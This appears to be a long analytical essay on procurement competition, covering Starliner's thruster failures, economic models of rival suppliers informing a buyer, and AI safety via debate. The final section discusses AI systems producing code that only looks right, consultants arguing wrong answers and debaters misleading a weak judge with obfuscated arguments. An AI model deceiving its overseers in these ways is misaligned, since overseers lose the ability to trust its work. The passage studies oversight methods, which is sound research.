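NASA knew before the launch that Starliner's service module was leaking helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters, and judged the leak small enough to accept. While studying the leak, engineers discovered that the spacecraft lacked the required backups for the engine burn that takes it out of orbit. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody had noticed it until weeks before astronauts were due to fly. Boeing and NASA worked out another way to perform the burn if some of the engines failed.

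More helium leaks appeared in orbit. As Starliner approached the station, five of the service module's thrusters stopped working. The capsule could no longer move forwards, and Wilmore and Williams had less control over where it pointed. The Space Review's *We failed them*, an account of the later investigation, explains that Starliner could not dock without recovering some of the thrusters. The crew and controllers got four working again, and the capsule docked. The investigators praised the decision to continue, because backing away or heading straight for Earth could have put more strain on the thrusters.

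Emily B (2026) writes in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that the flight computers stopped using the thrusters because the pressure in their combustion chambers went outside the limits set in the software. The thrusters had not broken. Heat was the main cause of the abnormal pressure, turning some of the oxidiser, the chemical that burns with the fuel, into vapour before it reached the chamber. Teflon seals in the valves also bulged out of place and restricted the flow. A defect in the valves' design and manufacture had left the seals poorly held, and the heat made this worse.

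NASA already had evidence of Starliner's heat and thruster problems from earlier tests and flights, so a second supplier could add little. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, and some thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights. According to The Space Review, NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. Isaacman said that the inquiries after the earlier flights had often stopped before finding the cause, fixed only the symptom, or left the failure unexplained.

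### Whether to bring the crew home in Starliner

The failed thrusters were in the service module, which burns up during re-entry, so engineers could examine them only while Starliner was still docked. They fired the thrusters in orbit and ran a similar one through the same sequence at a test site in New Mexico. The ground tests suggested that bulging seals had caused the failures. Boeing argued that the thrusters that had resumed working were performing well and that Starliner could bring the crew home. Some NASA engineers doubted that anyone could predict how the thrusters would behave during the long series of firings on the way down.

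The investigators later interviewed 66 people about this period. Technical teams said they had too little time to evaluate the data. Some felt that NASA had to prove the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Some thought forceful managers at both NASA and Boeing were lobbying for Starliner and presenting the data too optimistically. One said opposing them was like "pushing a rock uphill", and others remembered yelling in meetings.

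The arguments over how the crew would return did not get an orderly hearing, even though each side had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case, which might have helped the officials who had to decide. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them for fear of missing the one where the decision was made. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, later said that classifying the thruster failures as a mishap soon after docking would have made clear who had the authority to decide.

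On 24 August 2024 NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, and it landed in New Mexico two weeks later. During the descent a thruster in the crew capsule failed, this time because propellant left over from earlier use had reacted with air and corroded it. That left Starliner with one working thruster for one direction of control, and losing it too would have killed anyone on board.

Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, because the last thruster kept working. But the safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, because nobody had expected this fault when NASA made its decision.

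### How Dragon made caution affordable

NASA launched the next SpaceX mission, Crew-9, with two astronauts instead of four to leave seats for Wilmore and Williams. In an emergency before Crew-9 arrived, they would have had to leave on makeshift seats in a Dragon already at the station. They landed on 18 March 2025. Their short test flight had turned into 286 days in space, and two other astronauts had lost their places on Crew-9, but Wilmore and Williams didn't have to fly home in a spacecraft that NASA didn't trust.

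An invented example shows why this mattered. Suppose engineers think the chance of losing the crew in Starliner is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, with every value in that range equally likely, and that the chance in Dragon is 1 in 300. Starliner's average risk is then about 1 in 95, more than three times Dragon's, so NASA can choose Dragon without finding out where in the range the true figure lies. If Dragon were not available, and leaving the crew on the station for months without a reliable way to escape carried a risk of 1 in 50, Starliner would be the better choice, even with no new information about its thrusters.

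Because Dragon was available, those who doubted Starliner only had to show that its risk was uncertain and possibly high. If NASA had had no other vehicle, they would have had to show that returning on Starliner was more dangerous than staying on the station, which they could not have done with the data available by August.

Without SpaceX, NASA might still have found another way to bring the crew home. When a Soyuz at the station leaked its coolant in December 2022, Russia sent up an empty Soyuz to replace it. But NASA would have had to depend on Russia during the war in Ukraine, and it had started the Commercial Crew Program to end that dependence.

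### What SpaceX's success told NASA

SpaceX carried its first NASA astronauts in May 2020 and won certification that year. By the time of the inspector general's 2026 review, it had completed 12 crewed missions. NASA therefore knew that an American firm could build a safe capsule under this kind of contract, roughly how long that took, and that the job could be done for less than Boeing's price.

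The comparison also helped NASA interpret Boeing's delays. Both firms missed the original 2017 target, which suggests that it was unrealistic. Congress had given the program less money than NASA requested in its early years, and both firms had trouble with parachutes. But after SpaceX began regular flights, Boeing could hardly blame its further delay on the difficulty of the task. As in yardstick competition, subtracting the delay common to both firms leaves the part specific to Boeing, though only approximately, because the designs differed and SpaceX had its cargo capsule to build on.

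None of this explained why Starliner's thrusters failed. Dragon had different thrusters in a different arrangement, so its good record could show only that a capsule's thrusters can work. SpaceX's engineers may have known a lot about valves and overheating propellant, but they did not have Boeing's data, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in Starliner. Unlike Boeing in the tanker protest, SpaceX had no award to overturn by finding them. NASA and Boeing had to find the causes with flight data and ground tests, and they were still trying to do so when the investigators' report came out in February 2026.

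### When the buyer needs its second supplier

The investigation began in February 2025, and NASA released the 312-page report a year later, with many technical details blacked out. It contains 61 recommendations. NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category includes the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage or an unexpected loss of controlled flight. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight this way. The inspector general blamed ambiguous reporting rules for the delay and found that it held up important stages of the evaluation.

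The Space Review lists three root causes from the report, none of them technical:

- NASA's hands-off approach at the start of the program left it without enough data and knowledge to accept Starliner.
- Boeing did not integrate the design properly, so the thrusters operated outside the range for which it had qualified them.
- The program's culture aimed at having two successful providers, which led it to accept greater risk.

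The third cause directly links NASA's wish to keep two suppliers to the risks it took. When Isaacman released the report, he said NASA had let the goal of two providers "influence engineering and operational decisions", especially during and just after the mission. In his letter to NASA's staff, he said witnesses had routinely described a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

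The claim that NASA's wish for two providers affected its judgment of risk is credible but hard to measure. The evidence comes largely from interviews, many about events that people already regarded as a failure. Isaacman also blamed more than 30 launch attempts, which he said caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026). For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the planned launch was six months away or less. Such pressure can lead managers to take too many risks even when there is only one supplier. When NASA had to choose in August 2024, it chose SpaceX to bring the crew home, so the wish for two providers did not override every doubt.

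In 2019 the inspector general reported that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million more than its fixed prices, partly so that Boeing would continue as a second provider. SpaceX had no chance to make a similar offer. In 2026 the inspector general questioned another $127.9 million in payments to Boeing, because NASA had authorised Starliner missions before it was certain they would fly.

NASA could not reject Starliner without becoming dependent on SpaceX, so officials who reported that the capsule was unsafe were also threatening the competition that NASA valued. The Air Force did not have this problem when it rejected the YF-17, because it needed only one winner. It can be sensible to accept some extra trouble to keep a second supplier, but NASA could have kept Boeing by flying only cargo on Starliner until it understood the thrusters. It did not choose that course until November 2025,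 when it cut Boeing's firm orders from six missions to four and made the first a cargo flight.

### The decisions of September 2026

On 28 September 2026 NASA and Boeing announced a plan to finish certifying Starliner. Starliner-1, an uncrewed mission to the station, would launch in December or January, and astronauts would fly again in mid-2028. WUSF puts the cost to NASA at about $359 million, which covers fixing Starliner and certifying a new rocket, the Vulcan, to carry it. The rocket is partly a new requirement, since the Atlas V is out of production. Still, NASA is spending more money on a capsule it ordered at a fixed price, and on which Boeing has lost more than $2 billion.

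NASA also plans to use options for a fifth and sixth Starliner mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *NASA Sets Boeing Starliner Flight Return Plan*. Emily B describes a looser commitment, in which Boeing would get permission and money to start work on those missions only nearer their dates.

Starliner-1 had not flown by late November 2026, and the launch tracker Next Spaceflight listed 14 January 2027 as the earliest date. The mission will test barriers that block heat, parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and software that fires the thrusters in fewer pulses. In ground tests, these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100 degrees Fahrenheit. But Boeing will not finish redesigning the valves until after the mission, so the new valves will apparently first fly with astronauts on board.

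In Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026), Dana Weigel, who manages NASA's work in low Earth orbit, gave a new reason for continuing with Starliner. She noted that SpaceX has said publicly that Dragon and its Falcon rocket "won't be around forever". SpaceX wants to concentrate on its much larger Starship, and Emily B cites a report that it will retire Dragon by 2030. NASA could then need Starliner, for years a backup that didn't work, as its main way of reaching orbit.

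There may not be enough flights to justify the expense. NASA intends to retire the International Space Station around 2030. It has bought three more Dragon missions and may order another three. Emily B expects it to alternate the two capsules for a while and then use Starliner alone, which would mean only three handovers between the firms before the station closes. Isaacman predicts "near-endless demand" for flights to low Earth orbit afterwards, but The Space Review doubts it will come in time to save Starliner as a business.

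Dragon should still be flying when astronauts next board Starliner in 2028, so NASA could repeat the 2024 rescue if the thrusters fail again. After Dragon retires, NASA could do so only if Starship or another spacecraft is ready to carry crews.

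## How much the buyer must know for rivalry to inform it

In the tanker protest, Boeing's lawyers and experts found faults in the Air Force's evaluation that the officials responsible for it had missed. NASA also had two competing firms for its crew capsules, but it had only Boeing's help in working out what was wrong with Starliner.

One view is that rival contractors can substitute for the buyer's own expertise. Each firm knows the trade and gains when the other looks bad, so each will bring up whatever the other hides. The buyer mainly has to listen to both. If this is right, an agency with few engineers needs competition most, because it has the most to learn.

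The opposing view is that rivalry informs only a buyer who can design the test and interpret the result. Air Force officers had to decide that the YF-16 and YF-17 should attempt a whole mission on one load of fuel, and their pilots had to know what the results meant. A buyer without such people would hear two sales pitches and be unable to judge between them. If this is right, competition helps expert agencies most, and an agency with little expertise may do better with a firm it already knows.

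### A sceptical buyer and a single seller

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sufficiently shrewd and well-informed buyer may not need competition to learn them.

A radar's range is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 miles. The seller has a test certificate with the true figure, which it can hide but not alter. If it shows nothing, a trusting buyer assumes the average, 80, so a seller with a range of 90 or 100 will show its certificate. A buyer who realises this concludes that a silent seller has 60, 70 or 80, which average 70. A seller with 80 then gains by showing its certificate too. By the same reasoning, a seller with 70 also shows its certificate, and only a seller with the worst radar stays silent.

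The buyer has learned the radar's range without a rival or a test of its own, but it had to know a lot beforehand. It knew that range mattered, that the seller had a certificate, and that the seller wanted the range to look long. If the radar also overheats in the desert, a buyer that has never heard of this problem won't notice that the seller has said nothing about heat.

### What a rival can replace

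Competition does not generally rescue a buyer who lacks this knowledge and takes evidence at face value. But it does under two assumptions:

- The parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.
- For every wrong decision, some party who knows the facts would prefer the decision that a fully informed buyer would make.

Let *x* be the facts and *d\** the decision the buyer would make if it knew them. Suppose the buyer is about to make some other decision, *d*. By the second assumption, some party prefers *d\** to *d*. That party can prove *x*, so it does, and the buyer switches to *d\**. The buyer therefore always ends up making the fully informed decision, even if it has no idea who is biased or what anyone has left out.

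Here is an example with two sellers. Each radar costs 80, and each has a fault that both sellers know about and can prove.

| | Radar A | Radar B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyer, according to the brochure | 130 | 120 |
| Loss from the hidden fault | 40 (overheats) | 10 (expensive spare parts) |
| True worth | 90 | 110 |

A buyer who believes both brochures picks A. Seller B then proves that A overheats, which lowers A to 90, and the buyer switches to B. Seller A responds by proving the problem with B's spare parts, which lowers B to 110, but B is still worth more and keeps the order. If the spare parts problem had cost the buyer 45, the proof would have lowered B to 75 and the buyer would have gone back to A, again correctly. The seller with the better radar always gains from completing the comparison.

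Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also help an unsophisticated decision maker who is trying to advance the competing parties' welfare. If the right decision gives the parties the most in total, any decision that gives them less leaves at least one of them worse off, and that party has a reason to speak up. This finding applies better to a regulator dividing radio frequencies among broadcasters than to a weapons buyer, because the soldiers and taxpayers who suffer from a bad weapon are not among the bidders.

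### When the assumptions fail

If the sellers can make claims without proof, seller B will say that A's radar overheats whether or not it does, and seller A will invent a fault in B's. The buyer can then either believe every accusation and choose the radar with the less serious alleged fault, or disregard them all and rely on the brochures again.

The economist Mark Thordal-Le Quement modelled a decision maker who pays to consult experts one after another and cannot tell which are biased or verify what they report. Having more experts available, or even more trustworthy ones, can leave the decision maker worse off, because biased experts imitate honest ones to discourage further consultation.

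Many of the most important claims in a weapons purchase cannot be proved when the buyer needs them. In 1988 neither team could prove what the A-12 would cost. Boeing's complaints about the tanker were easier to check because the Air Force had to hand over its records.

The second assumption fails when the rivals share an interest in the buyer making a mistake. Suppose an enemy jammer lowers the value of each radar by another 70, leaving A worth 20 and B worth 40. The buyer should buy neither at a price of 80, but neither seller gains by saying so. Similarly, when Ford and General Dynamics competed to build the Army's anti-aircraft gun, neither could gain by warning that helicopter missiles would soon outrange both designs.

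Rivals who compete repeatedly for years may also learn to withhold information from the buyer. *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion* (2018) models two rivals who repeatedly provide information to a series of short-lived customers. When the rivals do not set prices, patient ones reveal less, and the most patient reveal nothing. When they do set prices, patient rivals can sustain almost any outcome. Two missile makers bidding every year do set prices, so under this model they could reveal a lot or very little.

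The argument also requires a rival who knows the facts. If seller B has never tried radar A in the heat, B can't tell the buyer how it performs there, and the buyer keeps A. SpaceX was in roughly this position with Starliner's valve seals. A buyer who knows that heat can be a problem could ask seller A for a heat test and treat a refusal as a bad sign, as the sceptical buyer did with the range certificate. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in some settings competition and a sceptical buyer are enough only in combination.

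The buyer must also understand the evidence it receives. Overheating lowers radar A's value by 40 only if the army will use it in hot places. An official who doesn't know where the army plans to use it might put the loss at 5, value radar A at 125, and buy it even after seller B has proved the fault. The unsophisticated buyer in the theory doesn't take the sellers' motives into account, but it still draws the right conclusion when it has all the facts.

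A well-informed rival can point out a fault the buyer did not suspect, but the buyer must still know enough to judge how much the fault matters. GAO's lawyers did not need to know much about aircraft to judge the tanker protest, because they only had to check whether the Air Force had followed its own rules.

### Why two partisans may search harder

So far the sellers have known the facts from the start. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to get someone to look for the facts. In their model, the decision maker cannot see how hard an investigator works and can base pay only on the decision that follows.

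In a hypothetical example, an agency may raise, cut, or keep its order for trucks. Evidence for raising it and evidence for cutting it cancel out, so the order changes only if the agency receives one kind without the other. Searching for either kind takes an investigator 4 units of effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time.

A flat fee gives a neutral investigator no reason to search, so the agency offers a bonus if the order changes:

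- If the investigator searches one side, the order changes 40 percent of the time.
- If the investigator searches both, it changes 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent of the time.

The second search costs 4 but raises the chance of the bonus by only 8 percentage points. The bonus therefore has to be at least 4 ÷ 0.08 = 50, and the agency pays 24 on average for work that costs 8. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would not raise the chance at all, and no bonus would be big enough to justify it. An investigator who had already found evidence for a cut would also do better to stop searching, or to hide any evidence for a rise.

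The agency could instead hire one advocate for raising the order and another for cutting it, and pay each only if the order moves that advocate's way. An advocate can win only by searching, and one who searches wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent of the time. A bonus of about 17 is enough to make searching worthwhile, so the two advocates together cost the agency about 8 on average, a third of what it would pay the neutral investigator. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that allows payment for the information itself as well as for the decision, also finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

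This is a good argument that rivalry makes contractors work to find evidence, but the buyer must still judge what they find. Each contractor will hide evidence that hurts its own side, so the buyer sees that evidence only if the rival also finds it. The rival also needs something to gain, as Boeing had in the tanker protest and SpaceX did not with Starliner.

### Private builders who avoid auctions

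Governments usually have to invite competing bids, but private companies can choose. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined private building contracts awarded in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. In almost half of the non-residential projects, the buyer negotiated with a builder instead of holding an auction.

The pattern of these choices suggests that auctions may work poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete, or few builders are available. Bajari and colleagues also suggest that auctions can discourage the buyer and builders from talking to each other. A builder who spots a mistake in the drawings has little reason to mention it before the award, since a correction would help every bidder. The builder can instead bid low, say nothing, and charge for the change later. Competition could then deprive the buyer of information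 that a single trusted builder might have volunteered.

This evidence favours the second position, because an auction seems to suit a customer who already knows exactly what it wants. But it only shows which method customers chose, and doesn't show what the buildings would have cost under the other method. Companies' choices are worth taking seriously because they spend their own money, though some may negotiate out of habit or because they know the builder socially.

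### More bidders for small defence contracts

In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) measure the effect of competition more directly. The Pentagon must generally advertise contracts above $25,000 on a government website, but it can choose whether to advertise smaller ones there. Contracts just above and just below this threshold should otherwise be similar, so a sudden change in results at the threshold probably comes from the advertising.

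They studied about 86,000 contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000, which 597 Army, Navy and Air Force offices awarded between 2015 and 2019. Offices advertised about 30 percent of contracts just below the line and 50 percent of those just above it. From this jump, the researchers estimated what advertising did to a contract:

- It attracted about 60 percent more bids.
- It lowered the price by 6 percent on average, or about $1,500 for a $25,000 contract.
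- It brought in winners who were 60 percent farther away from the office.
- It raised the chance of a cost overrun by 7.6 percentage points and the chance of a delay by 5.0 points, among firms with enough contracts to compare.

The overruns seem to have occurred because different firms won, rather than because the same firms did worse work. In comparisons of each firm only with itself, advertising still drew about two extra bids, but its effect on overruns fell to 2.2 points and its effect on delays to −1.3 points, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

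Some officials kept their estimates just under $25,000 to avoid advertising, which could have distorted the comparison. But such cases were few, and the results held when the researchers left out the contracts closest to $25,000.

The harm was concentrated in the most complex quarter of purchases, which includes medical services and running buildings. The price cuts were also largest there, at 9.6 percent compared with 4 percent in the simplest quarter. In a model of how firms decide to bid, overruns outweigh the price cuts for complex purchases. Under the cheapest policy, the buyer would advertise nearly all the purchases it can specify fully and few complex ones, saving 1.5 percent, or $104 million a year. These figures depend on the model, so they are less certain than the results at the $25,000 line.

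The study gives the first position little support. Extra bidders told the officials that someone would promise to do the work for less, but not whether that firm would do it well. Without advertising, officials could invite firms they knew, and this local knowledge apparently kept out some poor performers. (Officials also seem to have favoured familiar firms for reasons unrelated to price or overruns.)

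But rivals had little chance to inform the buyer in this setting. The firms submitted sealed bids, and no bidder had a chance to show that another was unqualified. The officials almost always had to accept the lowest bid that met the specification, so an expert who distrusted the lowest bidder could rarely reject it. The study therefore shows that price competition is a poor substitute for judgment in complex purchases. It provides much less evidence on whether rivals who can challenge each other would also be a poor substitute.

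In an earlier Italian study, however, Decio Coviello and Mario Mariniello found that advertising lowered prices without increasing delays. Carril and colleagues point out that buyers in the Italian auctions discarded the highest and lowest bids and chose one near the average of the rest. This rule protects a buyer from the winner's curse without requiring expertise, though it also gives firms less reason to bid low. The Italian contracts already attracted 36 bidders on average, so a few more may not have changed much.

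### Competent offices

Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, matched 122,533 federal contracts for services and construction from 2010 to 2015 with a yearly survey of government employees. They measured the buyer's competence by how staff in each of 96 bureaus rated the overall quality of their own unit's work.

Competence looks harmful in a simple comparison. The table gives averages for the two agencies with the highest competence scores and the two with the lowest. A performance score of 1 means no overrun, and 0.5 means the work took twice the money or time originally agreed.

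| | Competence | Cost performance | Time performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| NASA | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Department of Justice | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

NASA and the nuclear regulator probably do worse because they buy harder things. To separate the effect of competence from that of difficulty, Decarolis and colleagues looked at bureaus where relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff had died. Such deaths disrupt an office but are unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts. Using only the differences in competence linked to these deaths, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in competence (a typical difference between bureaus) shortens delays by 23 percent, reduces overspending by 29 percent and roughly halves how often the two sides renegotiate.

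If every bureau had been as competent as NASA's Glenn Research Center, which ranks in the top tenth, overruns would have been $14.7 billion lower, about a third of the sample's total.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The estimated effect is about ten times as large as the simple correlation, so it depends heavily on the method. A manager's death might also delay the contracts that person was handling, even if the office is otherwise as competent as it was. The researchers define competence broadly enough to include some of this disruption, but that makes the estimate less useful for predicting what training or hiring better staff would achieve.

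They also found signs that cooperation within an office matters more than individual skill. This fits two of the weapons cases, in which the buyer had the knowledge but did not use it when deciding. On the A-12, analysts saw the overrun coming, but no manager relied on their reports. On the tanker, an engineer had warned by e-mail that nobody had analysed the effects of higher speeds, but the evaluators accepted Northrop's answer anyway.

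The study only partly supports the second position. It suggests that competent buyers get better results, but that may be because they write clearer contracts or supervise the work better, rather than because they learn more from rival bidders.

### Measuring competition and competence together

The main results of these studies treat competition and competence separately. Carril and colleagues measured the effects of having more bidders, and Decarolis and colleagues measured the effects of having more competent offices. Decarolis and colleagues also examined how competence relates to the number of bidders, but that relationship can show only whether competent offices attract more rivals, not whether they learn more from each one.

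Both studies use the same federal contract database, so researchers could combine their methods to test whether advertising at the $25,000 threshold causes more overruns in offices with low competence scores than in offices with high ones. If rivals can replace expertise, low-scoring offices should gain at least as much from advertising as high-scoring ones. Low-scoring offices should instead get the same lower prices but more overruns if rivalry helps only buyers who can interpret it.

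Even this test would be limited, because officials buying at that level can do little with their expertise beyond writing a better specification. Larger contracts would be more revealing because officials can weigh a firm's past performance, but researchers would need another way to separate the effect of competition from the difficulty of the work. Experiments with AI debate avoid this problem, because researchers can choose how many systems argue and how much the judge knows.

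## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

In AI debate, the buyer is whoever trains an AI system and has to judge its work. Developers commonly ask people which of a system's answers are better, then reward the system for producing more answers like those. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If the system writes a 50,000-line program, people may reward it for code that only looks right. In a debate, a second AI system argues against the first, and the judge decides between them.

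### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to win a simple game:

1. Two systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss.

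The debates are mainly for training, and afterwards a system can answer questions without debating. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two systems argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge then only has to check how long a passport takes, rather than compare every destination in the world. Alice may not switch to Hawaii, because that would count as conceding. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument.

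The method can also settle questions that would take the judge too long to work out alone. Suppose Alice says there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. Bob objects, so she has to give a figure for each half of the range, and the two must add up to 170. If she gives the correct 95 for the numbers below 500, she has to claim 75 for the rest, where there are only 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split it in the same way. After about ten divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. For numbers up to a billion, they would need about 30 divisions.

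In theory, perfect debaters could help a judge with little computing time answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because they don't expect trained systems to play perfectly.

"AI Safety via Debate" first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that identified digits from a few pixels, and two systems argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, without using language. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The debaters could not fake evidence, because every pixel they revealed came from the image.

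Researchers usually test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces this comparison to a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues. In the usual version, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### An objection the judge can check

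Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a program that reads a list of waiting times and reports the average. The judge is a manager who cannot program. A second AI system, the critic, predicts that the program will fail on an empty list because it divides the total by the number of patients, which would be zero. The manager tests the program on an empty list, and it crashes.

The manager did not have to trust the critic or understand the rest of the program. If the critic had been lying, the program would have run normally and the critic would have lost. The manager did need to know that clinics sometimes have days without patients, because the fault would not matter if they never did.

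The system that wrote the program might reply that the admissions office never sends an empty list. The critic could then point to yesterday's file from the eye clinic, which is empty, and the manager could open it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a similar argument about a large software change. The argument narrows down to which version of a library the company has installed, which a human can look up quickly.

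Suppose the critic says the program will occasionally corrupt its records if two nurses update them at the same time. The program's author says the design prevents this. The manager can't read the code or reproduce the problem by trying it a few times, and so has to go by which system sounds more competent.

Whether the judge can check objections affects what the critic learns in training. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are faulty, and the critic is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its objection. If the judge can check every objection, the critic earns rewards only by finding real faults. It might find 36, and the judge would then be wrong about only four programs. If the judge can't check anything, the critic does best to object to all 100. The judge then rejects 60 good programs if it believes every objection, or accepts 40 faulty ones if it believes none. As in Milgrom and Roberts's theory,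 competition protects a trusting judge only if the rivals cannot fake their evidence.

### Closer to a protest than a fly-off

Debate resembles Boeing's protest over the tanker more than the fly-off between the YF-16 and the YF-17, whose result did not depend on how well either firm argued. In the protest, Boeing's experts pointed GAO's lawyers to a sentence in the request for proposals or a page in a flight manual, which the lawyers could check without knowing how to build a tanker.

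However, GAO had an easier job than many debate judges, because it had the Air Force's records and did not have to decide which tanker was better. A debate judge often has to decide which answer is true, sometimes seeing only the passages that the debaters choose to quote.

Boeing also raised many separate objections in its protest. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, Boeing would have had to pick one line of argument and stay with it. That would have been enough to win, but the Air Force would have learned about far fewer of its mistakes. This loss matters little if the judge only needs to reward the better answer, but it matters more if the judge wants to repair the answer.

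If a test is easy to run, the developer should run it whatever the debaters say. Programs are much easier to test than fighter aircraft, but nobody can try every possible input. A critic can help by suggesting which ones to test, as happened with the empty list.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In the prime number example, Bob could tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. But sometimes a debater knows that an argument is false and cannot find the false step. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated.

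Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick calculation, the Miller-Rabin test, shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She splits the range where its smaller factor could lie into ten parts and says that no part contains a factor. Bob knows that one of her ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. (RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.) Bob has to guess, and he will probably pick a part where Alice is telling the truth.

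Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can mislead the judge without knowing more than Bob. Barnes reported in 2020 that obfuscated arguments had arisen naturally in debate experiments. Contractors may face the same difficulty, since a firm can be fairly sure that a rival's bid is too low without being able to say which part of the aircraft will overrun.

An earlier solution requires the debater to write out the complete argument, including an answer to every plausible objection. The debater can then no longer hide a flaw in an unstated step, but writing everything out loses most of the saving in effort that made debate attractive.

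In the newer method, prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob (the estimator) says how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim where Bob's figure is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right about the direction and loses it if she is wrong.

In a simplified version of the factoring example, Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false, so she picks one at random and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.9:

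0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average, Alice gains nothing from a flaw she can't find. If all ten claims were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

This protection makes some correct arguments harder to defend, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose each supporting claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion then has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong. If an argument fails whenever any one of its ten claims is wrong, its *ρ* is 10, so a 1 percent doubt about each claim can become a 10 percent doubt about the conclusion. In their own, more stable example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4.

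An honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debaters break claims into smaller ones. When *d* is 3, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the argument that needs all ten claims. Training on such small rewards could be slow. The method will also reject a correct answer if only unstable arguments support it. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because a false answer still can't win on average.

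The estimator's work also grows quickly with the number of claims at each step. The bound includes the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims, which is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

### Debate against a consultant

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue about a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters had no hidden text, and found smaller gains over consultancy. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the debaters in studies like Khan's may have helped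 partly by quoting passages the judge lacked.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Each person gave an opinion on a claim, questioned either two debaters or one consultant for three rounds, and then decided again. All the AI systems were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. They ran 448 sessions of each kind.

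Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy slightly lowered it. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views, who scored 71 percent after debates and 56 percent after consultancies. Sceptics scored 69 and 64 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results of the consultancies depended heavily on whether the consultant was right. Combining the groups that Rahman and colleagues report separately gives these figures:

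| | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63 | 70 |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62 | 84 |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61 | 37 |

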